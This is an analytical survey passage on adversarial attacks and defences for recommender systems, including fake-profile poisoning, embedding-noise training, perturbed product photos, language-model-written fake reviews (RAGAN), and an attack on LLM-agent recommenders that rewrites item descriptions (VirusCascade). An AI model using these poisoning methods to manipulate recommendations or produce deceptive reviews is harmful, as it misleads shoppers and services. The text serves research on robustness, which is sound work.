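These measurements come from artificial graphs. On Cora-ML, a real network of scientific articles, half of the nodes with a single edge kept their predicted class through more than ten changes, but Gosch and colleagues only conjecture that the most resistant nodes are over-robust. They also found that models rank in the same order under a strong attack whether or not it accounts for changes in true class, while a weak attack can produce a different order. So the problem matters less for someone who only wants to know which model is harder to attack.

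For recommenders, g would have to give the ideal list for every possible history, and no real dataset contains all those lists. A researcher could simulate users whose tastes she has set herself, but her conclusions would then depend on how realistic the simulation was. The point about nodes with few neighbours probably applies to recommenders even without a simulation. Three changed clicks are less than 2% of the average MovieLens profile of 166 films, but they may replace most of the data a service has on a new user with four clicks.

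### Recommendations also move when nobody is attacking

One could count any large change in the recommendations as a failure, which avoids having to decide which list is correct. In *Rank List Sensitivity of Recommender Systems to Interaction Perturbations*, Oh et al. (2022) measured how much lists change after a trivial edit to the training data. They trained four sequence models on records of music listening, visits to places, Wikipedia edits and Reddit posts. They then deleted one randomly chosen interaction, retrained each model and compared the lists. They kept the random seed and starting values the same, so the deletion was the only difference.

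They compared lists mainly by rank-biased overlap (RBO). For each depth d, this measure takes the share of items that appear in the top d places of both lists. It then averages the shares and gives more weight to the top of the list:

RBO = (1 − p) · Σ pᵈ⁻¹ · (number of shared items in the top d) / d.

Identical lists score close to 1. The parameter p sets how quickly the weight falls, and Oh and colleagues give a recommended value of 0.9. After the random deletion, the score was mostly between 0.75 and 0.95 and occasionally below 0.6. In the Foursquare data, which records 192,602 visits to places, deleting one visit gave an average score of 0.78 for the least stable model and 0.93 for the most stable one. The lists of users unconnected to the deleted visit also changed.

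The usual measures of accuracy barely changed. Mean reciprocal rank, which averages 1 divided by the position of the item that the user chose next, changed by at most 0.0009. The share of cases with that item in the top ten changed by at most 0.0032. Oh and colleagues give two reasons why the rankings can change while accuracy barely does. First, a missing interaction slightly alters one update of the model's parameters, which alters all later updates. Second, training rewards a model for ranking the next item highly but does little to determine the order of the other items.

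It is unclear how large a change the RBO scores represent. Oh and colleagues put the RBO of two randomly ordered lists at about 0.5, which would make 0.78 a large disturbance. But their formula with p = 0.9 gives about 0.002 for two random orderings of Foursquare's 5,597 places. The baseline would be 0.5 if every depth counted equally. If they did use p = 0.9, the lists stayed much closer to each other than a baseline of 0.5 suggests.

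Counting a model as fooled whenever its list changes is a poor definition, because a single random deletion would then fool it about a large share of its users. An attack has to be compared with the changes that random deletions cause. Oh and colleagues consider these changes a fault in themselves and recommend the more stable of two equally accurate models. This seems right for one of their examples, a system that suggests medical treatments, where a typing error in one patient's record should not change another patient's recommendation. It is less clearly right for films, since two different lists may be equally good. Showing everyone the same bestseller list would also be nearly perfectly stable, so stability, like robustness, can be high even when the recommendations ignore the user.

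The experiment concerns training data, so it doesn't show how a fixed model would react to a change in the user's own history. Oh and colleagues looked for the most disruptive single interaction by counting how many later interactions, by the same user or with the same item, followed from it. Deleting it reduced the score of the most stable model on Foursquare from 0.93 to 0.67. The top ten changed most for users for whom the model was already inaccurate.

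### Could people's own inconsistency define a small change?

People do not rate consistently. In studies that asked people to rate the same films again, the root-mean-square difference between their ratings (the square root of the average squared difference) was roughly 0.56 to 0.82 stars. Researchers call this inconsistency natural noise, to distinguish it from false data that an attacker adds.

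Natural noise, the inconsistency in a person's own ratings, is an attractive candidate for the threshold that ratings lack. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that a classifier should ignore any change finer than the precision of an 8-bit image, and a person's inconsistency in effect limits the precision of her ratings. If she rates the same films twice within a short time, the meaning of her ratings is almost certainly unchanged, so both sets should lead to the same recommendations.

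A norm ball sized to match a user's natural inconsistency also allows changes that inconsistency would rarely produce. Suppose the average MovieLens user, with 166 ratings, rates all her films twice, and the two sets of ratings have a root-mean-square difference of 0.7 stars. The L2 distance between the two profiles is then 0.7 × √166, or about 9. If every rating that changed moved by one star, about 81 would have changed. But an attacker with an L2 budget of 9 could instead raise five films from one star to five, since √(5 × 16) is about 8.9, and few people are that inconsistent. A budget of 81 changes with no limit on their size is looser still, because it allows the attacker to reverse about half of her opinions.

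A limit of one star on each rating would exclude larger edits, but it would not restrict the direction of the remaining ones. Natural noise goes both ways and largely cancels across users. If 1,000 people rated a film again, and their individual changes had a standard deviation of 0.7 stars, the film's average would typically move by about 0.7/√1000, or 0.02 stars. If an attacker raised each of their ratings by one star, the average would rise by a full star. Each edit could pass for ordinary inconsistency, but the change in the average would be too large to be natural noise. To exclude this attack, the constraint would have to describe the pattern of natural changes, which a distance cannot do.

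A change within natural noise can still do harm. In *Rate it again*, Amatriain, Pujol and colleagues (2009) asked users to rate items they had already rated and used the answers to clean the data. Recommendation accuracy improved considerably, so ordinary inconsistency in the ratings had been distorting the predictions. They also studied the gains from repeating only some of the ratings, because asking people to rate everything again is impractical. *Critique on Natural Noise in Recommender Systems* objects that research on noise concentrates on accuracy and neglects how personalized the recommendations are.

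A service can estimate the noise in someone's ratings by asking them to rate a film again. There is no equivalent way to measure how much of a click history is accidental, because a second viewing is a new event.

Natural noise therefore seems more useful as the minimum change a model should tolerate than as a limit on what an attacker may change. A researcher with two sets of ratings from the same people could check, without an attack, whether a model gives each person similar recommendations from both. If it doesn't, the model is reacting to something other than taste.

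### The smallest edit can also be an explanation

Some researchers explain a recommendation by finding small edits that would change it. *PRINCE* (Ghazimatin, Balalau and colleagues, 2019) defines an explanation as the smallest set of a user's own actions whose removal would put a different item at the top of her list. The paper calls this a counterfactual explanation because it describes what would have happened if she had acted differently. The problem is the same one that Szegedy and colleagues posed for images, finding the smallest change that alters the output, except that *PRINCE* allows only deletions.

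In one example from Ghazimatin and colleagues, the system recommended a baby stroller to an Amazon customer who had given a high rating to a storage box for babies' things. Without that rating, the top recommendation would have been a device for streaming video to a television. Someone studying attacks might report that deleting a single rating was enough to fool the recommender, but Ghazimatin and colleagues offer the same fact to the customer as the reason for the recommendation.

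One method works on a recommender that scores items by a random walk through the graph of users, items, reviews and categories. The walk starts from the user and keeps returning to her, and an item scores highly if the walk often reaches it. The method calculates how much each of her actions favours the current top item over a rival. It then removes actions, starting with the one that favours the top item most, until the total turns negative and the rival wins. In a small example, one action contributes 0.095 and another −0.022. The total of 0.073 keeps the top item ahead, but removing the first action leaves −0.022, so the rival takes over. Actions don't affect each other's contributions in this comparison, so the method is certain to find the smallest set of actions to remove.

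One study tested 500 users from Amazon and 500 from the book site Goodreads, each with 10 to 100 actions. It explained each recommendation by finding the smallest set of the user's actions whose removal would replace it with another item. When the replacement had to come from the original top five, the average set contained 3.4 actions on Amazon and 1.7 on Goodreads. When it could come from the top 20, the averages were 1.8 and 1.1. An attacker who could delete actions from these histories would need to delete equally few. The number of deletions needed to change a recommendation therefore depends partly on which replacements the researcher accepts.

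Ghazimatin and colleagues regard this sensitivity as useful because it shows users how to get more relevant recommendations. In a survey of 500 online workers, 70% found explanations based on the user's own actions more useful than ones that traced a path through other people's purchases. This shows that people like such explanations, but not that the recommender was right to depend on those actions. One worker complained about a plumbing item that the system had recommended because of a rating for glue.

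The calculation doesn't distinguish an attack from an explanation, because the difference depends on who makes the edit and whether the user would endorse it. Making a recommender insensitive to the removal of two or three actions would protect Ana from an intruder, but it would also take away her easiest way of correcting the service, which is to delete the films she no longer wants it to consider.

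### Judging an attack by the attacker's goal

Much of this has a good answer for poisoning attacks. The publisher with fifty false accounts only wants its book to appear in more lists, so the attack has worked if the book's HR@10 rises, and we don't need to know any reader's ideal list to judge it. Oh and colleagues note that much earlier work on perturbing recommenders alters the rank of chosen target items, which fits this way of judging success.

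The case for keeping the recommendations unchanged is clearest when the added users are fake. A fake account is not evidence of anyone's taste, so the system should ignore it, and the natural reference is the list the system would have produced without the false data. In an experiment, the researcher can get this list by training a model on the clean data. The same approach works when an intruder plays a song from Ana's account, since the researcher has her original history and can assume that her taste stayed the same.

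This reply does not remove the need for a control. Deleting a random interaction may also change the book's rank, so a small rise may have nothing to do with the fifty accounts. The reply also does not cover attacks that try to make all recommendations worse. To measure such a decline, a researcher needs some standard of quality, usually the hidden next item, so the problem of the missing label applies here too.

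Knowing the attacker's goal also gives little guidance on how a defence should behave. Fifty real readers who discover the same book on the same day may produce nearly the same data as the publisher's accounts, and the service ought to recommend the book more often in response. A defence that gives little weight to new ratings would block the publisher's accounts, but would also hold back every new book that people really like. This defence would score well in an experiment that measures only whether the publisher fails. The experiment would also need to include a group of genuine new readers and check whether the recommendations still respond to them.

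## Can the small change be made to the model's internal numbers instead?

Unlike ratings and clicks, embeddings can change by small amounts. A researcher can add 0.01 to any number in an embedding, limit the total change with a norm and follow a gradient, as with pixels. Another approach perturbs the data itself, but lets each click take a fractional value during the calculation and rounds it to a whole click at the end. Both approaches can use the mathematics of image attacks, but it is less clear that either describes something a person could do to a recommender system.

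### Adversarial personalised ranking

He, He and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Personalized Ranking for Recommendation*, started from BPR, whose training examples are triples made up of a user and the two items being compared. Since a changed ID means a different user or item, they left the IDs alone and added the perturbation to the embeddings:

Δ_adv = argmax L_BPR(Θ̂ + Δ) over all Δ with ‖Δ‖ ≤ ε.

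Θ̂ stands for the current embeddings, L_BPR for the pairwise ranking loss and ‖Δ‖ for the L2 norm. The limit ε applies to each user's and each item's embedding separately. Finding the exact maximum is impractical, so He and colleagues adapted the fast gradient method of Goodfellow and colleagues:

Δ_adv = ε · Γ/‖Γ‖,

where Γ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the perturbation. Each embedding moves a distance of exactly ε in the direction that raises the loss fastest.

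In the five-film example, Ana's embedding is (0.9, 0.1), and the model gives a probability of 0.67 that she prefers film A to film D. With ε = 0.2, the noise moves her embedding to (0.76, 0.24), film A's from (1.0, 0.1) to (0.80, 0.08), and film D's from (0.1, 1.0) to (0.30, 1.02). Her scores for films A and D become 0.63 and 0.47, and the probability falls to 0.54. With ε = 0.3, film D scores higher than film A.

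He and colleagues tried this on a matrix factorisation model with embeddings of 64 numbers. One dataset came from Gowalla, a social network on which 54,156 people had recorded visits to 52,400 places. They measured accuracy by normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), which is higher when the model ranks a user's hidden visit nearer the top of its first 100 recommendations. At ε = 0.4, random noise lowered NDCG by 1.6% and adversarial noise lowered it by 21.2%. At ε = 1, adversarial noise lowered it by 55.4%, although the model's accuracy at ordering the training pairs fell by only 5.1%.

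He and colleagues took these results as a sign that the model had overfitted its training data. Part of the contrast at ε = 1 probably arises because losing even a small share of comparisons can put a place far down the ranking. A place that loses 5% of its comparisons with unvisited places has about 2,600 of Gowalla's places above it, so it can't reach the top 100.

Later accounts give different figures for this experiment. Anelli and colleagues report drops of 10% for random noise and 55% for adversarial noise, a ratio of about 5, at a noise level of ε = 1. The original paper gives a ratio of 13 at ε = 0.4. The two ratios need not conflict, because they refer to different noise levels.

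To make the model less sensitive, He and colleagues added the loss under noise to the ordinary loss:

L_APR(Θ) = L_BPR(Θ) + λ · L_BPR(Θ + Δ_adv).

They called the method adversarial personalised ranking (APR). The weight λ sets how much the added term counts. Training works as follows:

1. Train the embeddings with ordinary BPR until they have mostly settled. Before that point the model is not yet overfitting, so the noise has no purpose.
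2. Draw a triple at random and calculate the worst noise for its three embeddings.
3. Treat that noise as fixed, and adjust the embeddings to reduce both terms of the loss.
4. Discard the noise and return to step 2, until accuracy on a separate set of held-out interactions stops improving.

With ε = 0.5 and λ = 1, the model became more accurate even without noise. On data from the review site Yelp, the share of users whose hidden business appeared in the top 100 rose from 17.2% to 18.8%. Across three datasets, the average improvement over BPR was 11.2%. It also tolerated noise better. On Gowalla, noise of 0.5 lowered NDCG by 2.9% instead of 26.3%, and noise of 2 lowered it by 29.2% instead of 78.0%.

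Some of this tolerance may come from longer embeddings. He and colleagues found that APR lengthens the embeddings, which makes noise of a fixed size matter less. If every embedding doubled in length, all the scores would quadruple and the rankings would stay the same, but noise of 0.5 would be half as large relative to each embedding. They argue that APR must do more than this, because longer embeddings alone would not improve the model's predictions of hidden items. That is a fair point about accuracy, but it does not show how much of the added tolerance is due to length.

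### Stronger noise and noise scaled to each user

Anelli and colleagues replaced the single step with many smaller ones, as projected gradient descent does for images. Each step has length ε/4, after which the method cuts back any number that has moved more than ε from its original value. On the Last.fm listening data, a single step with ε = 0.5 lowered NDCG in the top ten from 0.203 to 0.122. After 25 steps it was 0.008, about as bad as random recommendations. A model trained with APR started at 0.242 and fell to 0.215 after one step and 0.115 after 30, so the training protected it only partly.

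They also report that multi-step noise with ε = 0.1 does as much damage as single-step noise with ε = 0.5, and conclude that it needs only a fifth of the budget. This comparison is unfair because ε means different things in the two methods. In the single-step method, it limits the L2 length of the change to an embedding. In the multi-step method, it limits the change to each of the embedding's 64 numbers separately, so with ε = 0.1 an embedding may move by up to 0.1 × √64 = 0.8, which is more than the 0.5 allowed in the single-step method. Repeated steps probably do find more damaging noise, but the experiment doesn't show that they need less of it.

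Xu and colleagues were concerned that the direction that raises the loss most may take a user's embedding towards people with different tastes, or to a point that corresponds to no existing user. Their method instead moves the embedding towards one of the user's nearest neighbours, picked at random. Training chooses only how far to move it, within a limit, so as to raise the loss. This keeps the noise closer to plausible tastes, although a point partway between two real users may not match any history either.

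Training image models against perturbations has often reduced their accuracy on unaltered pictures, whereas APR increases accuracy. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Collaborative Filtering for Robust Recommendation*, looked for an explanation in a recommender simple enough to analyse. It has one item, which each user either likes (+1) or dislikes (−1). Users' embeddings scatter around an average vector if they like the item and around the opposite vector if they dislike it. The model predicts a user's opinion from the sign of the dot product of the user's embedding and the item's.

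They proved that, after some ordinary training, one more round of adversarial training gives a lower probability of error than one more round of ordinary training. The result also holds when the data contains fake users. It requires the scatter to be small and ε to be less than ‖u‖/(ηλ), where ‖u‖ is the length of the user's embedding and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. The same inequality must hold with the average vector's length in place of ‖u‖.

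The theorem is weaker support for adversarial noise than it first appears. If ε is zero, the adversarial loss is 1 + λ times the ordinary loss, so a round of training moves the embeddings further than ordinary training would. Some of the advantage after one round therefore comes from faster learning, not from the noise. The limit on ε is also very loose. With λ = 1 and a learning rate of 0.05, it allows noise 20 times as long as the user's embedding, whereas He and colleagues saw accuracy drop sharply when ε exceeded 1.

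More usefully, the limit grows with the length of the user's embedding, so Zhang and colleagues gave each user a separate noise level, ρ · c. Here ρ is the same for everyone, and c is the logistic function of (‖u‖ − m)/m, where ‖u‖ is the length of the user's embedding and m is the average length. The noise level is 0.5ρ for a user whose embedding has average length, 0.73ρ for one twice that long, and 0.38ρ for one half that long.

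They tested this method on data containing fake users, a much more realistic threat than noise. Two attacks, "random" and "bandwagon", build the fake profiles by simple rules. The other two optimise the profiles and come from *Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2021) (DP) and *Revisiting Adversarially Learned Injection Attacks Against Recommender Systems* (2020) (Rev). The comparison also included *Adversarial Collaborative Filtering for Free* (2023), a successor to APR. The table gives results for matrix factorisation on Gowalla, in per cent. Recall@20 is the share of a user's hidden items that appear in that user's top 20. The other columns show the share of real users who had the promoted item in their top 50, so lower is better.

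| Training method | Recall@20 without attack | Random | Bandwagon | DP | Rev |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 11.35 | 0.148 | 0.120 | 0.201 | 0.246 |
| APR | 13.06 | 0.201 | 0.184 | 0.034 | 0.261 |
| *Adversarial Collaborative Filtering for Free* | 13.20 | 0.204 | 0.169 | 0.303 | 0.350 |
| Noise scaled to each user | 13.48 | 0.070 | 0.064 | 0.021 | 0.079 |

All three forms of adversarial training improved accuracy, but APR made three of the four attacks more successful than against the undefended model, and its successor made all four more successful. The differences are small compared with the variation between runs; for example, APR's figure of 0.201 for the random attack has a reported spread of 0.091. On Yelp data, APR reduced the success of all four attacks. Scaling the noise to each user was the most effective defence on both datasets. Across all the datasets, it cut the attacks'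 hit ratio by roughly half compared with the best competing defence (44.92% in the paper's introduction, 49.92% in its results section).

### What does noise on an embedding measure?

Users can only click, rate or open accounts, and the service calculates the embeddings from the results, so no user can add noise directly to an embedding. Anelli and colleagues say their noise does not represent an intruder who enters the system and changes its parameters. They suggest that similar variation might arise when a service updates its model after new users or products arrive. They may be right, but an update would not push every embedding in its most harmful direction. On Gowalla, the noise has a separate direction for each of 106,556 embeddings, and an attacker with a few hundred fake accounts has far less control.

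A small change to an embedding may also correspond to no possible history. Take a recommender that calculates a user's embedding as the average of the embeddings of the films she has watched. Ana has watched A and B, so hers is (0.95, 0.25). There are five ways to change her history by one film:

| Change | New embedding | Distance moved |
|---|---|---|
| Add C | (0.90, 0.23) | 0.05 |
| Remove A | (0.90, 0.40) | 0.16 |
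| Remove B | (1.00, 0.10) | 0.16 |
| Add D | (0.67, 0.50) | 0.38 |
| Add E | (0.63, 0.47) | 0.38 |

With ε = 0.2, the noise that most favours D over A would move Ana's embedding to (0.81, 0.39). None of the 31 histories that contain at least one film gives that embedding, and the closest one any of them gives is 0.09 away. The ball of radius 0.2 also excludes two of the five single-film changes, so a model could pass every test inside the ball and still change its recommendations when someone plays film D from Ana's account.

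Distance between embeddings is also a poor measure of how differently two models behave. If we reverse the sign of every number in every user and item embedding, the dot products stay the same and so do the recommendations. But Ana's embedding moves from (0.9, 0.1) to (−0.9, −0.1), a distance of about 1.8.

Noise on embeddings is better understood as a stress test of the model's parameters. It shows whether small shifts in a trained model's numbers would ruin its rankings. The same noise also serves as a regulariser when added during training, discouraging the model from fitting its data too closely. This use has the best evidence, since APR improved accuracy on unattacked data. Resistance to fake profiles is a separate property, and the two did not occur together on Gowalla.

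APR's gain in accuracy may come with a narrower range of recommendations. In the experiments of Anelli and colleagues, the APR-trained model was more accurate than the ordinary one on Last.fm, but users' top-ten lists contained only 3,847 different items in total, down from 6,220. On MovieLens the number fell from 2,247 to 1,486. Some of APR's stability could therefore come from recommending fewer items, as with the bestseller list. The experiments were not designed to separate this effect from genuine robustness.

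More recently, researchers have used embedding noise to design attacks. Attackers who don't know which model a service uses normally design their fake profiles against a substitute model and hope the effect carries over. In *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning*, Xie, Yang and colleagues (2026) added bounded noise to the substitute's embeddings, chosen to weaken the attack as much as possible, and designed the profiles to succeed despite it. The noise represents the attacker's uncertainty about the real model, so it doesn't need to correspond to anything a user could do.

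They tested this on MovieLens, adding fake users equal to 1% of the number of real ones. Against a recommender trained with BPR, 2.9% of real users had at least one of five target films in their top 20 before any attack. An existing attack raised this to 3.3%, and the same attack with noise raised it to 4.3%. When the service used the same type of model as the substitute, the noise added less, from 7.4% to 7.8%, as one would expect if the noise helps with unknown models. The method seems to work, but their theoretical argument for it assumes that the real model's embeddings lie within ε of the substitute's. The sign-reversal example makes this doubtful even for two models with identical recommendations.

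### Fractional clicks and rounding

An attack that a person could carry out must end in whole clicks or ratings. Trying every combination to find the best ones is infeasible. The version of MovieLens that Xie and colleagues used has 3,232 films, and a typical fake profile contains 38 of them, so the number of possible profiles for a single fake user has 89 digits.

Most optimised attacks therefore use continuous relaxation. They let each click take any value from 0 to 1, adjust these values by following the gradient, and convert the result to zeros and ones at the end. *Revisiting Injective Attacks on Recommender Systems* (Li, Di and Chen, 2022) describes this as the common procedure of gradient-based attacks. For star ratings, *Poisoning Attacks to Graph-Based Recommender Systems* (2018) and *Influence Function based Data Poisoning Attacks to Top-N Recommender Systems* (2020) let each rating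 be any number from 0 to the maximum and then convert it to a whole number. *Towards Adversarially Robust Recommendation from Adaptive Fraudster Detection* (2022) instead gives each number of stars a probability and starts by assuming that every fake user rates every item, so the final conversion has to both choose the stars and cut each profile down to its permitted size.

An intruder can't make a fractional click any more than they can add noise to an embedding, but fractional clicks exist only during the calculation. Converting them to whole ones can destroy the calculated effect. Suppose a model takes a user's viewing history as input, and an intruder wants film T to appear in her recommendations. T's score has to rise by 0.6. Adding P, Q, R or S, four films she hasn't watched, would raise it by 0.50, 0.45, 0.40 or 0.35 respectively, and these effects add up. The intruder may add only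 one film.

One added click has an L2 norm of 1, so a researcher might relax the problem by allowing any fractional changes with an L2 norm of at most 1. The best change for each film is then its effect divided by the L2 norm of all four effects, 0.857. The table shows this solution and three ways of turning it into whole clicks.

| | P | Q | R | S | Films added | Rise in T's score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
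| Optimised fractions | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.41 | – | 0.86 | T appears |
| Keep the largest value | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | T does not appear |
| Round up from 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.95 | Over the limit |
| Round up from 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1.70 | Over the limit |

The fractional attack succeeds comfortably, but no permitted attack succeeds, because even the most effective film, P, raises the score by only 0.50. The relaxed problem allowed too large a change because the norms that agree for whole clicks differ for fractions. The optimised solution has a squared L2 size of 1, an L1 size of 1.98 and an L0 size of 4, so a limit meant to allow one added film allowed fractional changes totalling nearly two.

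If the researcher limits the sum of the fractions to 1 instead, the best solution puts everything on P, and rounding changes nothing. This works because the effects in the example add up, which they generally don't in a real recommender. Suppose four readers each have a different favourite book, and a fake profile brings the promoted book into a reader's list if it contains at least 0.4 of her favourite. The profile may contain two books besides the promoted one. Half of each favourite is enough to reach all four readers, but after rounding to two whole books, the profile reaches only two. The four halves sum to 2, so limiting the sum of the fractions to 2 would not have prevented this loss.

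Nobody seems to have measured directly how large this gap is for real recommenders, but there is some indirect evidence that it matters. *Revisiting Adversarially Learned Injection Attacks Against Recommender Systems* uses a cut-off of 0.2 to decide which fractional values become clicks, and suggests trying several cut-offs to find the one that gives the attack the most influence. This search would be pointless if rounding made no difference, but the suggestion doesn't show how large the difference is.

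Xie and colleagues round the fake profiles during the optimisation. After every gradient step, they set the N highest-scoring items in each profile to 1 and all others to 0, so the final profile needs no further conversion. If this is applied literally, however, a gradient step too small to change which items are in the top N has no effect, and the search again moves in jumps. Edits to sequences have the same problem, because an optimised embedding has to be replaced by that of a real item.

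Because of this gap, a paper that measured an attack's success on fractional profiles would overstate what an attacker could achieve, so only a hit ratio calculated after rounding should count. A failed attack is harder to interpret. In the four-film example, we can check every permitted change and see that none works. With 3,232 films we can't, so a rounded attack may have failed because the model is robust or because rounding threw away a solution close to one that works.

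For small problems, researchers could measure exactly how far the relaxed attack falls short of the best possible edit. There are only 161,700 ways to add three films from 100 candidates to a user's history. If the model takes that history as input, a computer could score every edit without retraining the model and compare the best one with what the relaxed attack finds.

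## What counts as unnoticeable in the pictures and text that people see?

Unlike ratings and clicks, product photos, descriptions and reviews are seen by people. Many recommenders use them, partly because a photo or description provides information about a new item before anyone has clicked on it. The definition of "unnoticeable" for images applies to product photos almost unchanged. Text is harder because it consists of separate words, and an attacker can only replace a word, not change it by 3%.

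### Product photos

Visual Bayesian personalised ranking (VBPR) is the best-known recommender that uses photos. An image classifier trained beforehand converts each photo into a feature vector, which contains 2,048 numbers if the classifier is the widely used ResNet-50. VBPR then calculates

score = pᵤ · qᵢ + hᵤ · (E cᵢ).

The first term is ordinary matrix factorisation, where pᵤ and qᵢ are the user and item embeddings. In the second term, cᵢ is the feature vector of the item's photo, and E is a learned matrix that shortens it to the length of an embedding. The embedding hᵤ represents the user's taste in appearance.

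An attacker who changes the pixel values changes cᵢ and therefore the score. Pixel values can change in small steps, a norm can limit the change, and a shopper can look at the result. The second assumption behind the image definition, that the right answer stays the same, also makes sense again. If a shopper sees the same shoe in both photos, she has no reason to want it more, so it should keep its place in her list.

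*Adversarial Training Towards Robust Multimedia Recommender System* (Tang, Du and colleagues, 2018) gave the first demonstration. The researchers trained VBPR on pictures from the image-sharing site Pinterest and chose a user, one picture she had interacted with and three she had not. VBPR ranked the first picture above the others. The researchers then altered all four pictures by the fast gradient sign method with ε = 0.007 (slightly less than 2/255 on a scale from 0 to 1). The changes were hardly visible, but the first picture ranked much lower. This is a single example, and a seller normally could not alter the competing pictures.

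Cohen, Sar Shalom and colleagues (2021) studied that more realistic case in *A Black-Box Attack Model for Visually-Aware Recommender Systems*. Online shops often use sellers' photos, so a dishonest seller can alter their own. The attack changes the photo in up to 20 steps, each moving a colour value by at most 1 on the scale from 0 to 255, so the L∞ budget is 20/255. This is 2.5 times the customary budget for CIFAR-10 and five times the one for ImageNet.

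Cohen and colleagues stopped at 20 steps because noise became noticeable after that, mostly in the white backgrounds of product photos. The altered photos then had an average structural similarity to the originals of 0.942 out of 1. This is weak evidence that the changes were unnoticeable, because pictures of two different animals also scored highly on this measure in Sharif and colleagues' tests. Redgrave and Czajka's participants usually noticed a change of 8/255. A colour value changes by the full 20/255 only if every step goes in the same direction, so many of the changes will be smaller, but an attentive viewer would probably still notice them in some of these photos.

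The table shows how often the attack put an item in a particular user's top 20, for 100 randomly chosen user-item pairs. The rates before the attack were close to zero.

| What the attacker can see | Clothing | Electronics |
|---|---|---|
| The whole model | 91% | 60% |
| The item's position in the user's full ranking | 53% | 27% |
| Only the top 1% of the ranking | 23% | 50% |

Photos improved the recommender's ranking accuracy by 23% for clothing but only 2% for electronics, yet the attack still worked on electronics. Attackers who knew more generally did better, though the last figure for electronics is an exception. These attacks assume that the attacker knows the user's history. When the attacker targeted all users and saw only the top 1% of the rankings, the item reached the top 20 for about 1.6% of users.

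A conspicuous change had much less effect. When Cohen and colleagues replaced an item's photo with that of the most popular item in its category, the item rose by thousands of places on average but almost never reached a top 20.

The budget limits only how the final photo looks. An attacker who can't see the model has to work out how to change the photo by uploading slightly altered versions and watching the item's rank. In the table, attackers without full knowledge needed 640 uploads per item. A shopper might not notice the change in the final photo, but a shop that logs uploads could easily notice a seller who replaces the same photo 640 times.

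The budget is also stricter than the attacker needs, because shoppers never see the original photo and the altered one only has to look like an ordinary product photo. Gilmer and colleagues' point about spam applies, since a seller can start from any picture he likes. A seller may also raise his item's rank by taking a better photo, which nobody would call an attack.

### Defences for photos

Tang and colleagues trained their recommender against noise, much as He and colleagues did in adversarial personalised ranking. They added the noise to the feature vectors because including the image classifier in training would have been slow and likely to cause overfitting. The recommender became more accurate on unaltered photos. The share of users whose hidden item ranked in the top ten of 1,000 candidates rose from 18.3% to 20.3% on Pinterest and from 17.5% to 18.6% on Amazon. For Pinterest pictures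 not in the training data, the improvement was 74%.

This method does not change the classifier. Tang and colleagues suggest two possible reasons why a small change to a photo can have a large effect. The classifier may turn it into a large change in the feature vector, or the recommender may be too sensitive to small changes in the vector. Their training addresses only the second.

*Securing Visually-Aware Recommender Systems* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) puts a filter in front of the recommender instead. One network tries to restore the clean photo and another tries to recognise altered ones, so the recommender needs no change. They tested it on two Amazon fashion datasets against the fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent. They report that it protected VBPR better than existing defences and detected altered photos with high accuracy.

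*Virus Cascade* (Hao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites two 2026 attacks on recommenders in which a language model processes pictures and text together. One makes the classifier mistake products from a rarely recommended category for products from a popular one, and the other promotes new items that have no click history. According to the paper, attacks have become more varied, while research on defending these recommenders is still limited. A filter designed to remove pixel noise may not help against changes to the text.

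### Three measures for text

Researchers use three main measures to judge whether altered text would stand out. The first is perplexity, which measures how hard a text is for a language model to predict. For a text of N words,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) · Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁)),

where p is the probability that the model gives to each word after reading the words before it. If the model gives the four words of a short text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16, the perplexity is about 5.7. The words were on average as hard to predict as a choice among 5.7 equally likely ones. Fluent text has a low perplexity and garbled text a high one.

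The second measure is ROUGE, which compares two texts by the words they share. ROUGE-1 counts shared words, and ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of neighbouring words. ROUGE-L measures the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. All three run from 0 to 1. The third measure is to ask people whether a text looks manipulated.

Here is how ROUGE scores two invented edits to the sentence "This tuner clips to the headstock and runs for ten hours."

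| Edited sentence | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| This tuner clips to the headstock and runs for forty hours. | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Attach it to a guitar's head; the battery lasts ten hours. | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.36 |

The first edit makes the sentence false by changing one word, while the second changes most of the words but keeps the meaning. ROUGE ranks the false sentence as much closer to the original, and norms on pictures have the same flaw. Perplexity would probably not distinguish the two sentences either, because both are ordinary English.

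The first edit also shows how a small change to text can alter the right recommendation. If the tuner really ran for forty hours, the service should recommend it to more people.

### Fluency

An invented review has no original to compare it with, so researchers can't use ROUGE and have to rely on fluency or human judgment. *Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems* introduces RAGAN, an attack that invents reviews. It adds fake users numbering 3% of the real ones and has a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, write a review to match each star rating. The prompts include three real reviews as examples and a random instruction about style. The tests used Amazon reviews of musical instruments and car products and Yelp reviews, with 10,261 to 30,120 genuine reviews in each set.

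They measured the average perplexity of the fake reviews with an older language model, GPT-Neo, and found it was lower than for R-Trojan, an earlier attack by the same group, which used GPT-2 to write its reviews. The comparison shows that the newer reviews are more fluent, as expected from a much stronger language model. It doesn't show how closely they resemble real reviews, because both sets are fake.

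They also plotted real and fake profiles on a map, and the fake ones were scattered among the real ones. But the positions came from the detector that RAGAN's profiles had been optimised to fool, so some overlap was to be expected. No human raters took part.

Perplexity does not measure whether a review is true, and the published examples describe invented customers and events. In a review of a guitar stand, the customer explains that getting the guitar out of its case is a struggle "At my age". In another review, the customer had to ask for the bill twice at a sushi restaurant. The researchers criticise R-Trojan's reviews as factually inaccurate, but RAGAN's reviews also contain false statements, which are more fluent and harder to check.

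Hao and colleagues used all three measures on VirusCascade, an attack on recommenders in which a language model acts as an agent for each user and item. The system keeps a written memory for every agent, rewrites these memories after each interaction and uses them to rank items. The attacker rewrites one item's existing description to include selling points borrowed from popular products, such as comfort or durability, and adds fake users equal to 5% of the number of real users.

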